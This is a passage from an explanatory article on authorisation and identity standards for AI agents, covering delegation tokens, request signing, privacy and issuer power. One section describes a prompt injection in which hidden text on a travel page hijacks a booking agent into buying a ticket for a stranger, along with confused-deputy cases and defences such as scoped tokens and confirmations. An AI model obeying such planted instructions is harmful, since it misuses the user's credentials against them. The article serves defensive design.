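| Standard or proposal | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access tokens | Finished standard; NIST described version 2.1 as a draft in February |
| OAuth token exchange | Narrower tokens for other agents | Finished standard |
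| HTTP Message Signatures | Signatures on parts of a web request | Finished standard |
| Web Bot Auth | Signed requests from bots and agents | Working-group draft of 1 September, which expires on 5 March 2027 |
| Signature Agent Card | Descriptions of agents that sign requests | Draft of May 2026 |
| A2A card signatures | Signed descriptions of agents | Optional feature since 2025 |
| OpenID Connect for Agents | Agent details and delegation chains | One author's proposal |

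The finished standards predate the current interest in agents, and the parts designed for agents are mostly drafts. A company can already give an agent a limited token for its own systems, but it can't rely on an outside service to be able to interpret a chain of delegation.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

An agent ID that stays the same across websites can reveal what a user does, much as a tracking cookie can. The login provider can also see which services each agent uses. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service so that services can't easily match their records, but the login provider would still see all of the agent's logins. Verifiable credentials would avoid this, because the user's software stores them and shows a service only the facts it needs. However, developers would have to rebuild features that OAuth systems already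 have, such as renewing and revoking tokens.

For signed web requests, Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role rather than a person. But the investigators in the phone scam example need to find the person behind the agent. For IDs to help, someone has to keep a record linking them to users, which a government could demand or a thief could steal.

People who run their own agents have no company to issue an ID, and might lose access to services that require one. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made website certificates easy to get, as a model for issuing agent IDs. They recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, possibly with limits on how much those agents can do. Similarly, Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is a bot or is hiding anything.

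These replies address the cost of getting an ID, but a website could still reject the ID or admit only a few well-known operators. South foresees a two-tier web in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

A large identity provider could also cut an agent off from every service that relies on it. Web Bot Auth has no central issuer. Anyone with a web address can publish keys, so a dishonest operator can abandon one address and start again at another, which the protocol doesn't try to prevent. Websites will therefore probably rely on lists of trusted operators, and whoever compiles the most popular list could have almost as much power as a central issuer.

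### Valid credentials in the hands of a hijacked agent

Suppose the booking agent reads a travel page with hidden instructions to buy a ticket in a stranger's name. If the agent obeys this prompt injection, the airline receives a genuine token from the right agent for a purchase within its limits. The token shows that the employee authorised the agent, but not that this instruction came from the employee. Requiring the agent to sign the request wouldn't help, because a hijacked agent would sign it too.

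A confused deputy is a program that outsiders trick into misusing its permissions. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no right to change the billing records, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

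Hardy's solution was for the user to supply the right to write to a file along with the file's name. A request to overwrite the billing records would then fail, because the user did not have that right. This is harder to apply to an agent, which needs the employee's rights to do its job and receives the attacker's text in the same sequence as the employee's request. The NCSC's rule is meant to achieve the same effect by dropping an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

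In 2026, distillers tried to exploit a confused deputy problem in OpenAI's API by moving encrypted reasoning traces between conversations. The traces were genuine, but the API decrypted them for the model without checking that they belonged to the conversation. OpenAI's remedy was to tie each trace to its conversation, which is similar to tying an access token to one agent and one service.

Limited scopes don't stop an agent from being hijacked, but they reduce the damage. If the token permits one ticket for up to $600 in the employee's own name, the most an attacker can buy is one unwanted flight for the employee. With the employee's password, the agent could spend as much as the account allows. South and colleagues prefer such limits to instructions in a prompt because ordinary software enforces the limits, whatever the model has read. They suggest that a language model could translate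 an employee's plain request into rules for the employee to approve. They acknowledge that an attacker could also target the translation, and that the employee might miss a subtle mistake.

Asking the user to confirm a single action can stop a harmful purchase that is within the limits. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an extension of the OpenID login standard, the authorisation server sends a request to the employee's phone, and the agent waits for an answer. This check works only if the employee sees what the agent is actually about to buy. CIBA lets the agent supply a message for the employee, so a hijacked agent could describe the wrong flight. Having the airline write the message from the actual order would be safer.

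Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties approval to the contents of the order. The user signs an "intent mandate" containing the general instruction, and later a "cart mandate" for the exact purchase. If the user has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself once a purchase meets the stated conditions. A hijacked agent could then make any purchase that meets those conditions, so the user is relying on them alone for protection.

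Users also stop reading confirmations if they get too many. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of actions within seconds, too many for anyone to review. Confirmation therefore works best for rare actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The booking agent could search for flights without asking and request confirmation only before paying.
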